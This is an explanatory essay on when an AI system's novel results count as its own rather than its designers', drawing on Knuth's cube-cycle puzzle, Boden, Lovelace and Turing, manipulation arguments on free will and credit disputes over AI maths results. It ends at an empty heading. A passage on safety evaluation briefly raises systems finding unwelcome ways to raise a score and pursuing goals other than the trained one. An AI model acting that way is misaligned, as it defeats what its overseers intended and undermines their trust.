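# When a system's novelty counts as its own rather than its designers'

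## What goes into a novel result

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce game moves, designs and mathematical proofs that nobody had thought of before. For every such result, people choose the problem, write the software around the system and decide what counts as success. The rest comes from training, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until its outputs score well on large amounts of data. Whether the novelty belongs to the system or to its designers depends on how much people and training each contributed, and on what "belongs" means.

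### One result and its parts

In *Claude's Cycles* (2026), the computer scientist Donald Knuth describes a case small enough to examine in detail. He had spent several weeks on a puzzle for a future volume of his textbook, *The Art of Computer Programming*. The puzzle concerns a cube of points, m along each side. Three one-way steps lead out of every point, one along each axis, and a step off the far face re-enters at the opposite face. The task is to find a rule that works for every m above 2 and sorts all the steps into three closed routes, each passing through every point exactly once. Knuth had a solution for m = 3. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by experiment for each m from 4 to 16, which made a general rule likely but did not provide one.

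Stappers then gave the puzzle to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) that Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. Claude wrote and ran small programs in 31 numbered "explorations", most of which produced nothing useful. In exploration 15, it regrouped the points into layers according to the sum of their coordinates. In exploration 20, a randomised search found a particular solution. Claude returned to that solution in exploration 30 and noticed that within each layer, the choice of step depended on a single coordinate. In exploration 31, about an hour after the session began, it turned this regularity into a general rule that works for every odd m. Claude made no progress towards a general rule for even m, and Stappers stopped when Claude could no longer write working programs. Other people settled the even case within days, using models from OpenAI.

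The table lists what went into the odd-m result, with the name that each part will keep from here on.

| Part | Meaning | In Knuth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The score or reward that people specified for the system to increase | A pass-or-fail target: three routes, each through all m³ points, using every step once |
| Problem statement, or rules | The wording that fixes what counts as a legal candidate | Knuth's own paragraph, which Stappers passed on unchanged |
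| Search space | The set of candidates that the chosen problem formulation allows the system to consider | One of six arrangements at each point; for m = 3 that makes 6²⁷ candidates, about 10²¹ |
| Search procedure | The written algorithm that generates, compares and selects candidates | Backtracking, simulated annealing (the randomised search) and similar methods, in programs that Claude wrote |
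| Evaluator | The program or person that scores candidates | Claude's test programs; Stappers, who checked every odd m from 3 to 101; Knuth, who wrote a proof |
| Scaffold | The prompts, tools, memory and control code that people place around a model | The means to run programs, a notes file, Stappers's reminders to update it, his restarts after errors |
| Training data | The material from which training drew the system's behaviour | The data on which Anthropic trained the model |
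| Learned component | The part whose behaviour training set, usually a neural network | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Choice of what to report | The decision, by people, about which outputs others get to see | Stappers sent Knuth the success; Knuth published it together with the failure on even m |

Some of these parts have more than one author. People wrote the search procedure in AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In Knuth's case, the learned component wrote the search programs, though it used standard methods. Knuth's wording determined which arrangements were legal, but it did not mention the division into layers that made the pattern visible. According to Knuth, Stappers's coaching was about the notes file, not the mathematics.

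Knuth's later analysis helps to identify the hard step. He counted 4,554 solutions for m = 3 and showed that 760 of them, about one in six, extend to all odd m by a rule of the type Claude found. Single solutions were easy to find, since one of Claude's backtracking programs had found one for m = 3 in a tenth of a second. The hard step was finding the general rule, which the learned component did by extracting a pattern from the output of a search program. It is hard to say whether the learned component or the search program deserves the credit. After exploration 25, Claude dismissed simulated annealing in its log as a route to a general construction, yet the rule came from a solution that annealing had found.

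### The same parts in other results

The mix varies a great deal. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results that resolve or substantially advance open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays the company's account that a single agent working from a single prompt generated almost all of them, which is close to the least scaffolding possible. A prompt can still matter. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, after the company told it not to give up. The encouragement contains no mathematics, but only a run without it could show whether the model would have found the proof anyway.

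AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to computer programs, is nearer the other end. *AI discovers "X"*, a post by the blogger tarun360, points out that its developers recast the search for a faster way to multiply 4×4 matrices as a continuous optimisation problem that standard methods could handle. For most of the open problems they tried, outside mathematicians suggested the problem and advised on how to formulate it. The post likens this to the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem, for which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken broke the problem into pieces and had a computer work through them. The comparison is fair for how the problems were formulated, but less so for how candidate solutions were produced, since Appel and Haken relied on brute-force computation, whereas AlphaEvolve's language models suggested heuristics of their own.

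Sometimes a system produces a result other than the one people asked for. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an employee's request that Claude attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a then-open problem about the points where a certain function equals zero. The attempt failed, but along the way Claude drew on decades of earlier work by mathematicians to raise the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The employee chose the topic and the original goal but did not ask for this result.

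People also work on a result after it appears. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper on routing in networks, credits Claude Opus 5.5 in its acknowledgements with discovering an initial algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard. The human authors then simplified both, replaced one subroutine, checked the correctness and wrote the text, so the published algorithm is partly theirs. Humans changed less in Anthropic's December 2026 counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, an old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the company credits an internal Claude model, and that the company's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Three separate proof-checking programs accepted the formal version, so software was the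 main evaluator.

The choice of what to report is the easiest part to overlook. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a yield of roughly 9%, and that the company published its prompts for only ten. OpenAI described an earlier set, in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), as a selection. A correct proof stays correct however many other attempts failed, so in mathematics selection does little to undermine any single result, but it matters a good deal when estimating how the system will do on the next problem. With a picture or a piece of music, where no program can certify success, the person who picks one output from a thousand may be supplying taste that the system lacks.

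### New to whom, and new in what way

"Novel" has two meanings that need different evidence. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to whoever came up with it, and H-creative (H for historical) if it is also new to everyone else. Likewise, a machine's idea is *new to the system* if it was not in what the system was given or trained on, and *new to history* if no one had produced it before.

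Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, illustrates the difference with a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. But Boden adds that an adult who had steered the conversation and mentioned one or more of the key ideas would have reason to withhold the credit. The same worry applies to a system's output, since the prompt may have supplied the key ideas.

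Knuth's case may involve both sorts of novelty or only one. The final construction was new to history as far as Knuth knew, though a correspondent later found a relevant paper he had missed, which did not solve the problem. An intermediate pattern that Claude labelled "serpentine" was not new to history. Knuth recognised it as the modular Gray code, a classical sequence he had described in an earlier volume of his own textbook. Whether it was new to Claude depends on what the training data contained, which can't be determined from the session log.

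Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea arises.

- **Combining** puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- **Exploring** moves through an established style of thought, with its own rules, and finds things in it that nobody had visited. A new chess combination or a new sonnet is of this kind.
- **Transforming** changes one of the rules, so that ideas become possible which were impossible before. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. When Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring, he opened up a whole new branch of chemistry.

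Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred. Any change of rule, however trivial, allows something new, so someone has to judge whether the change was fundamental. She also insists that exploring should not be dismissed, since professional scientists and artists do it nearly all the time. Claude's work on the cycles looks like exploring, because Claude found a better way to describe the space but did not change the rules Knuth had set for the puzzle.

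Whoever built the space deserves some credit for what is found in it. Boden's example is BACON, a family of programs from the 1970s onwards that recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from experimental data. Its designers had primed the programs to look for mathematical relationships and to try the simplest first, so Boden describes them as "spoon-fed with the relevant questions". The greater achievement of the scientists BACON imitated was to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all. By that standard, Knuth keeps a large share of the credit for the cycles because he asked the question, and Anthropic's employee gets a smaller share for the new bound on the zeros.

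### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The doubt that a machine can originate anything is older than electronic computers. In the 1830s and 1840s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished. In 1843 Ada Lovelace translated Menabrea's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* from French into English and added long notes. In one note she warned against exaggerating the machine's powers and wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers based tests of machine creativity on this remark. Lovelace did think people could get unexpected results from the engine by inventing laws for series at will and having it compute numbers they would not otherwise have thought of obtaining. She doubted that this would be of much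 use.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in the paper that proposed his test of machine intelligence. He agreed that nothing known in her day gave reason to credit the Analytical Engine with originality. But the engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one capable of originality. He then considered two versions of her objection.

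One objection holds that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," and explained that this was mostly because he calculated hastily and guessed wrong. He expected critics to say that the surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine, and he answered that the same would be true of a surprise from a book or another person. This is the weaker half of his case, because surprise depends on what the observer has worked out in advance, and a very simple mechanism can produce it. Elsewhere in the paper he mentioned a program, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict its replies from earlier ones, but nobody would credit that program with ideas.

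The other version says that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known general principles. This reply holds up better. If a debt to one's teachers ruled out originality, it would rule out most human originality too, so the fact that people trained a system is not enough to decide either way whether its work is original.

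The words "know how to order" are central to Lovelace's claim. The engine's operators would have prepared a card for every kind of operation, but Turing observed that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. A defender of Lovelace can still say that people ordered the training and the search, and that everything afterwards was merely a consequence. Turing thought this argument wrongly assumed that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. Knuth, for example, still did not have the rule for odd m in his puzzle after several weeks, even though it followed from a paragraph he had written himself. Boden makes a similar point about AARON, a drawing program whose creator, the painter Harold Cohen, called it a better colourist than himself. She accepts that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but argues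 that programs would have no bugs if programmers could spell out in advance everything they wanted.

Some critics think the output is the wrong thing to examine. In *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, Zeng (2026) argues that a machine is genuinely creative only to the extent that it also identifies what is wrong or missing in a situation, observes what its intervention changes, and redefines the problem in response.

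### Three decisions that depend on the answer

People who build, test and regulate AI systems have to act on some view of where a novel result came from, so the dispute affects more than who gets credit.

Responsibility is the most familiar case. When a system produces a harmful design or carries out a harmful plan that nobody had thought of, an investigator has to decide whom to hold responsible: whoever set the objective, built the scaffold, wrote the prompt, or released the output. "The system came up with it" may be an accurate report or an excuse, and the investigator would start with the list of parts to find out which.

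Safety evaluators have to rate a system's autonomy, meaning how far it can get in a dangerous task without skilled help. Stappers restarted Claude after errors and kept reminding it to maintain its notes. Crediting the whole session to the model would overrate its autonomy, but testing the same model without a notes file or a way to run programs might underrate what it can do.

The source of a system's novelty also affects which goals to expect from it in situations unlike those it met in training. If the novelty comes mostly from a search procedure that designers wrote to raise a score they also wrote, that score is a good guide to what the system will do next, including any unwelcome ways it may find to raise the score. The score is a weaker guide if the novelty comes mostly from the learned component, because a network can score well throughout training and still have learned to pursue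 something else.

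## Choosing what "its own" is to mean

Whether the rule for odd m was Claude's own depends on what a judge means by "its own". It could mean that nobody foresaw the rule, that nobody who knows the system can explain how the system reached it, that the decisive information first appeared inside the system, or that the rule expresses lasting tendencies of the system. Each meaning fails in at least one case, but a judge who knows where it fails can still use it for the decisions it suits.

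### Unpredictability

In the simplest sense, a result is the system's own if its designers did not foresee it. The rule for odd m meets this definition, since neither Knuth nor Stappers had it. But so does every output of a random number generator, and so would the replies of Turing's number program.

Requiring the surprise to be valuable as well does not solve this, as an example quoted in the blog post *The Lovelace Test Responds* shows. Because of a hardware fault or a programmer's bug, a robot assembling a bumper attaches the spare tyre to it. Some designers see the misplaced tyre as the first step towards a new kind of car, half saloon and half sport utility vehicle. The result is unforeseen and valuable, yet it would be odd to credit the robot with originating a car. Nothing about how the robot works explains what is good about the result, and the people who saw its promise did the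 inventing.

### Inexplicability

In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a stricter standard. They complained that Turing's test encourages programmers to trick the judges, and they wanted one that depends on what a system's own designer can account for. They named it the Lovelace Test, after Ada Lovelace. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets out its conditions. A system passes if and only if:

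- it produces some output;
- it does so through processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error;
- its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

The tyre robot fails either way. A hardware fault is a fluke, and a programmer can track down a bug.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that Bringsjord and his co-authors found Turing's appeal to surprise "mysterious" at best. They held that computers do unintended things because programmers are not clever or careful enough, or because hardware fails, and that none of this counts as originating anything. *The Turing Test* replies that people originate something almost every time they talk, because they produce new sentences that suit the occasion. Language models now do this too, so either they routinely originate things or "originate"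 has to mean something more demanding.

Riedl reports the criticism that no system can pass the Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time, and could work out which data a learning system needed. Whether this is right depends on what counts as an explanation, but the test doesn't pick out originality on either of two readings. If describing the data, the training procedure and the arithmetic that followed is enough, every output of every network has an explanation and nothing passes. If an explanation has to give reasons that a person can follow, networks pass constantly, even when they sort photographs of cats from those of dogs, because their designers often can't say why a network classified a particular photograph as it did.

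A deeper problem is that the test measures the designers' ignorance. Suppose two companies run identical copies of a network, but one has much better tools for tracing what happens inside it. The same move could then count as original at one company and unoriginal at the other. Bringsjord and colleagues might accept this, since they define the test as a relation between the system, its output and its architect. But a judge can't learn about the system itself from a test that gives different results for identical systems.

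Riedl responded with a replacement, Lovelace 2.0, which drops explanation. A human evaluator asks for a type of artefact, such as a story, and adds constraints one at a time, while a referee vetoes combinations that would be unrealistic for an average person to meet. The score is the number of constraints at which the system first fails, averaged over evaluators. This is a sensible measure of ability but a weak measure of ownership, because a person chose every constraint.

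### Causal origin

A third possible meaning is that a result is the system's own if the decisive information first appeared in the system after people had fixed the design. What the designers could predict or explain no longer matters. Information is decisive if it takes someone from the problem statement to the result. For odd m, it was the pattern that Claude found within the layers, which no person had supplied.

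Causal origin works as a standard only if information counts as having "first appeared" when something first works it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the world is deterministic, so that its past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, then in one sense nothing really new ever happens. The same is true of a program whose output follows from its code and its input. A judge who treats whatever a design implies as already present in the design will conclude that no machine originates anything, and perhaps that no person does either.

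Even then the standard is too broad. The fault that misplaced the tyre occurred in the robot after its designers had finished. A program that tries every candidate in a fixed order until one passes a test also produces information that nobody had before, but it adds only speed.

The judge must also say which system is meant and when its design ended. One of Claude's backtracking programs found a solution for m = 3. For Stappers, that solution arose inside the system he was using, but if the system is Claude alone, the solution arose in a tool that Claude had designed. If the design ended before training, a proof that the network memorised from its training data counts as having arisen in the system, which is absurd. Setting the end after training makes everything the network learned part of the design, including skills that no person wrote or intended. The later date is better for most purposes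 because it keeps borrowed ideas from counting as new, but it also credits the designers with learned skills that they may not understand.

### Attributability

The last candidate is attributability, the sense in which an act expresses the agent that did it. If a man sneezes at an auction and the auctioneer takes it for a bid, he caused the bid, but it doesn't express anything about him. An AI system's result is attributable to it if the result came from standing dispositions, meaning tendencies that hold across different tasks and wordings. The misplaced tyre fails this test because the fault was not a tendency of the robot. A method that a model repeatedly applies to unrelated problems would pass.

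A pocket calculator shows that attributability is not enough by itself. Its answers express a very stable disposition to add correctly, and some of its sums will be ones nobody has done before. A judge therefore has to ask for more than a stable disposition, perhaps one that designers did not write in directly. Philosophers of free will have argued at length about whether it matters who gave an agent its dispositions.

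De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* surveys cases about people, including two from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was younger, but he was not wholeheartedly behind it. He freely set out to overcome this reluctance, succeeded, and went on to kill a man. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erased her values overnight and implanted Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, and acts on it. Both killings express the killer's dispositions at the time, but many people judge that only Chuck is responsible.

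Sally resembles a finished model that someone retrains to behave differently, because both have an earlier character to erase. A network in its first training run has none, so a better comparison for it is an agent whose maker shaped it from the start.

### The designed zygote and the four cases

Mele also describes such an agent. Fischer quotes the case in full in *The Zygote Argument remixed*. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. From the state of the universe and the laws of nature, she works out that a particular zygote, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into a man who will bring the event about. She assembles it atom by atom. The man, Ernie, grows up sane, self-controlled and good at deliberating. Thirty years later he weighs his options, decides that a certain act is best, and performs it. The argument built on this story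 has two premises. The first is that Ernie is not free or responsible for anything, because of how Diana made his zygote. The second is that there is no significant difference between the way his zygote came about and the way any zygote comes about in a deterministic universe. It follows that determinism rules out freedom and responsibility for everyone. Mele is undecided about the first premise, so he does not endorse this conclusion.

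Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion in four steps, in each of which a Professor Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to settle the outcome.
2. Manipulators program Plum in advance, much as Diana does with Ernie.
3. An egoistic society brings Plum up to have the same tendencies.
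4. Plum acquires them in the ordinary way, in a deterministic world with no manipulator.

Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the button case, and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects whether Plum is responsible. If both claims are true, he is not responsible in the ordinary case either.

In what philosophers call a hard-line reply, the manipulated agent is responsible after all. Harry Frankfurt held that how freely a person acts does not depend on how the conditions that lead him to choose came about. Fischer argues for something similar, starting with a version of Ernie's story in which his conception is an accident. John and Mary conceive him despite using contraception, and nobody would think that this bears on what he is responsible for at thirty. Now suppose they had wanted a child, or had even wanted a son who would do exactly what Ernie does at thirty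 and had timed his conception to ensure it. Ernie at thirty would be exactly the same man, as he would if Diana took his parents' place, so Fischer sees no reason to judge him differently.

Fischer calls the result a stalemate. Someone who starts with Diana concludes that Ernie is not responsible, someone who starts with John and Mary concludes that he may be, and the argument gives no reason to start with one rather than the other. Michael McKenna worked through Pereboom's cases in reverse in the same way. He argued that an open-minded person should be undecided about Plum in the ordinary case and, if the cases do not differ, should remain undecided back to the button case. *Resisting the manipulation argument* (McKenna, 2014) developed this hard-line position further.

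A soft-line reply rests on a difference that matters. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) identifies one in the button case, where the neuroscientists' intervention undermines Plum's intentional agency itself. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom describes even Fischer's reply to the four cases as a soft-line one, at least initially. De Marco and Cyr say the usual worry about such replies is that an opponent can devise a new case that lacks whatever difference is proposed. For instance, one might excuse Sally because the psychologists bypassed her own powers of judgement, but that excuse doesn't apply to Ernie, since Diana finished her work before he had any such powers.

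If these arguments apply to machines at all, they give little reason to think that training stops a system from owning its results. Developers know far less than Diana did, because they write a training procedure without working out which moves or proofs it will produce. So if Ernie's act is his own despite Diana's exact plan, a network's move should be its own too. If Pereboom is right, people do not own their acts in the required sense either, and the machine is no worse off than they are. The exception is a view on which ownership depends on the maker's intentions. On that view, training a network to win at Go takes away less of its ownership than training it to play one particular move.

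McKenna also suggested that manipulated agents may be just as responsible for what they do afterwards, but responsible for fewer things, because they are not responsible for the characters they act from. This fits trained systems well, since a proof can be the system's own even if its trainers produced the dispositions behind it. The button case still limits this claim. When a user types the key step into the prompt, the result only passes through the system and is not its own, however stable the system's dispositions are.

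### Whether discovery takes insight

Philosophers of science have also approached ownership by asking what a discoverer must be like. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, judged AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by the standards psychologists use for insight in animals. Ravens can get food hanging on a long string by pulling up a length, stepping on it and pulling again, and some do so at the first attempt. Researchers who credit them with insight usually point to an ability to run through possible actions mentally before trying them, and to a general understanding of how objects behave that carries over from one kind of problem to another.

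Halina finds a counterpart to the first in AlphaGo's search procedure, which plays out possible continuations before the program chooses a move. The procedure favours moves it has seldom tried, so it can go beyond what the program learned in training. But AlphaGo has nothing like the general understanding. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points earns extra points. Human players can adjust to such a change, but AlphaGo cannot, because it has learned only one board size and one set of rules. Halina concludes that it lacks insight of the animal kind, yet still credits it with Boden's transformational creativity, because it overturned conventions that Go players had relied on for generations. That is a generous use of Boden's term, since the rules of Go stayed the same.

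The complaint about narrowness applies less well to language models. Claude, for example, was not built for Knuth's puzzle and used general methods to work on it.

In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman reject the approach of listing mental capacities. One view they oppose is Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini's. She argued in 2025 that a finding counts as a discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field and the finder has some reflective grasp of that competence. Her principles explain why a Roman child who fell through a hole into Nero's buried palace did not discover it. They also seem to exclude AI systems, whose outputs may rest on accidental features of the data and which may be unable to assess their own reliability.

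Duede and Friedman answer with the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed some "scruff" on the chart recorder of a radio telescope. She could not say what it meant or whether it conflicted with any theory, only that it differed from the rest of the sky, so she gathered more data and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The scruff came from the first known pulsar, and she is widely accepted as its discoverer. The example shows that a discoverer can do without deep expertise. A discoverer may still need some competence, since Bell Burnell knew what a normal trace looked like and recognised that this one deserved a second look.

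Duede and Friedman propose that to discover something is to reveal or bridge a gap in what people know, and they use this in place of a definition based on mental capacities. Their main example is a program-writing system built around a language model. The task was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. The model wrote scoring rules for choosing a bin, other software tested them, and the best ones went back to the model for improvement, about a million times. The resulting rule packs items tightly but avoids leaving small spaces that nothing will fit. Duede and Friedman credit the discovery to the AI because, they argue, the human researchers could not have made it alone.

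This account avoids some bad arguments against machines, but its boundaries raise problems. The farmers who dug up the first pieces of China's Terracotta Army in 1974 exposed something that archaeologists could not yet explain. Duede and Friedman don't count this as a discovery by the farmers, because the find was an accident and not a success, but that difference is hard to explain without bringing back some notion of skill. They exclude calculators because these only speed up work that people could in principle do themselves. By that standard, what counts as a machine's discovery depends partly on what people can do. And even if the researchers needed the model to find the packing rule, it could hardly have found the rule without the software that separated good rules from bad.

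### A collective that discovers

Duede and Friedman allow that the discoverer may sometimes be a collective, a view Elinor Clark and Donal Khosrowi defended in 2022. Clark and Khosrowi reject the assumption that every discovery has a discoverer who did all or most of the important work. They hold that a group of people and machines makes the discovery, and that its members contribute in different ways and to different degrees.

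They illustrate the problem with Eric, a research assistant who knows no biochemistry. By following instructions with great skill, he calculates the shapes of proteins far faster than his colleagues could. It seems wrong to call him the discoverer, since others devised the method and interpreted the results, but it seems just as wrong to call him a tool. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is in much the same position.

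Clark and Khosrowi suggest weighing each contribution by several features: how much difference it made, how hard it would have been to replace, how much time and effort it took, how directly it bore on the discovery, how original it was, and how far the contributor led the work or acted independently. No single feature is necessary or sufficient. A funder may make all the difference and still be replaceable by another funder. A mechanic who maintains a particle accelerator's cooling system may be irreplaceable but not contribute directly to any particular finding. AlphaFold does well on every feature except leadership, because it did not choose the question or the method. Some newer systems would do better on leadership, such as Claude with its new bound on the Riemann zeros, which nobody had asked for.

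Clark and Khosrowi argue, much in the spirit of Turing's remark about teaching, that enabling something is not the same as doing it, so people don't deserve all the credit just because they built and ran the machine. They offer no formula for dividing the credit. Their features can conflict, and the value of one contribution may depend on the others, so two careful judges could divide it differently. Shared credit is less tidy than naming one discoverer, but it fits Knuth's case better than crediting Claude or Stappers alone.

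### Matching the sense to the decision

When an investigator uses unpredictability to judge a harmful result, it matters more whether the designers could have foreseen the harm with reasonable care than whether they did, since otherwise carelessness would excuse them. Causal origin then helps identify whose contribution made the difference.

When an evaluator rates a system's ability to carry out a dangerous task, the main question is the causal origin of the result. The evaluator should count whatever tools and scaffold a real user would have as part of the system. A predictable result that the system reached alone can be stronger evidence of autonomy than a surprising one for which an expert supplied the crucial idea halfway through.

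Knowing whether designers can explain a system's outputs helps in deciding how closely to supervise it. Designers who cannot explain an output cannot check the reasoning behind it, so they have to test the output itself. The Lovelace Test measures whether they can explain it, which is a fact about the designers' position.

Attributability is the sense to use for predicting what a system will do in new situations. A standing disposition is likely to show up again, whoever put it there, but a success that happened only once or depended on a lucky prompt is little evidence about the next case. The collective view is the best guide for dividing scientific credit, because it lets people record what the machine contributed without first settling whether it is a discoverer.

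## Checking that the result is new and where its ideas came from

An idea that the system took from somebody else is not the system's own novelty in any sense of "own". It is not the designers' novelty either, however much of the system they built. A judge therefore has to look for earlier versions of the result, and of the ideas behind it, in the literature, the prompt and the training data.

A literature search can show that a result is not new to history, but to judge whether it is new to the system, the judge needs to know what the prompt and the training data contained. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's 372 results from October 2026 came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Such a certificate can establish that a theorem is true, but not that it is new in either sense.

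### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of them that marks which are still open. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running Aletheia, a Google DeepMind mathematics agent, on 700 of the open ones.

Aletheia has three parts, each calling a Gemini language model. A generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier looks for mistakes, and a reviser tries to repair them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or Aletheia reaches a preset limit on attempts, in which case it can report failure. Feng and colleagues made the verifier separate because they had noticed that the model could recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer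 look better supported than it is.

The run produced 212 candidate answers, of which mathematicians could clearly grade 200. They found 137 wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 were meaningfully correct, in the sense that they answered the question Erdős evidently meant to ask. The other 50 answered some easier reading of the words. The mathematicians then compared the 13 with the literature and sorted them into four groups:

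- **Autonomous resolution:** Aletheia found the first known solution.
- **Partial solution:** Aletheia was the first to answer one part of a problem that has several.
- **Independent rediscovery:** Aletheia worked out a solution, and people later found that somebody had published one before.
- **Literature identification:** Aletheia located an existing solution that the database had missed.

Four of the 13 meaningfully correct answers were new, in whole or in part. The other nine problems already had solutions. The 13 answers made up 6.5% of the gradable answers, and the four new ones made up 2%. Feng and colleagues rate the novelty of three of the four as negligible and the fourth as minor, on a scale they propose for such results.

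One of the nine shows how hard the search can be. Erdős posed problem 397 in 1980, and it was still listed as open when Aletheia solved it. The problem turned out to be nearly identical to a question in the 2012 selection test for China's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The test was on a public forum, so the solution may have been in the model's training data.

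Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism". A model can reproduce an argument from its training data without citing it, and its users may not notice. The word "independent" in the third group is therefore partly an assumption, because the mathematicians could establish that an earlier solution existed but not that the model had never seen it.

Asking the system for its sources does not reliably solve this problem. After Aletheia's model was trained to use web search, it invented far fewer papers but still made subtler errors. In one answer, it credited a "classical result" to a 1976 paper that exists but does not contain the result.

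### The dispute over OpenAI's ten results

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. Critics soon objected to its treatment of earlier work in two of them, and explained why in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

Astra lowered the best known upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Its proof applies the Mellin transform, which rewrites a function in terms of how it behaves under scaling, to Cohn–Elkies functions, which mathematicians use to show that no packing can exceed a given density. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) that OpenAI had presented this step as the proof's first innovation, although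 it was already in a paper he had co-written in 2016. A web search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" had returned that paper as the first hit. Miller was nevertheless deeply impressed by the main result.

Miller also wrote that OpenAI had not cited the 2016 paper. According to flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a blog post hostile to OpenAI, OpenAI's paper does cite it once, for a preliminary step. A citation for that step does not credit the 2016 paper for any other. The two accounts may describe different versions of OpenAI's paper.

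The second result concerns groups, collections of operations that can be combined and reversed, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if reshufflings of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy. For more than 25 years, nobody had found a group without this property, until Astra constructed one. The Rényi Institute (2026) explains which parts of the argument came from earlier papers.

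| Step in the proof | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Finite networks that approximate a certain kind of group split, after a negligible change, into well-connected pieces called expanders | Kun, 2016 |
| A good enough approximation on a single expander puts strict conditions on certain related groups | Kun and Andreas Thom, 2019 |
| The separate pieces can be matched to give one approximation to which the 2019 theorem applies | Astra |
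| A carefully chosen copy of a known group, Thompson's group V, breaks those conditions, so the approximation cannot exist | Astra |

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, found the result less novel than it first appeared. He accepted that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier ideas in the paper, and the Rényi Institute confirms that the manuscript lists the two theorems as its principal inputs. He objected mainly to the publicity. OpenAI first announced that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", which the 2016 and 2019 papers contradict. OpenAI later changed the wording.

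In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness, was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. OpenAI had also argued in its announcement that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent how it was produced. That argument is about how to divide credit between OpenAI's staff and its model, whereas the critics were asking about the credit due to earlier mathematicians. By 16 August, Miller had still received no response.

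Both theorems were new, but the use of the Mellin transform was not. The announcement also overstated the gap that Astra closed.

### Laboratory results

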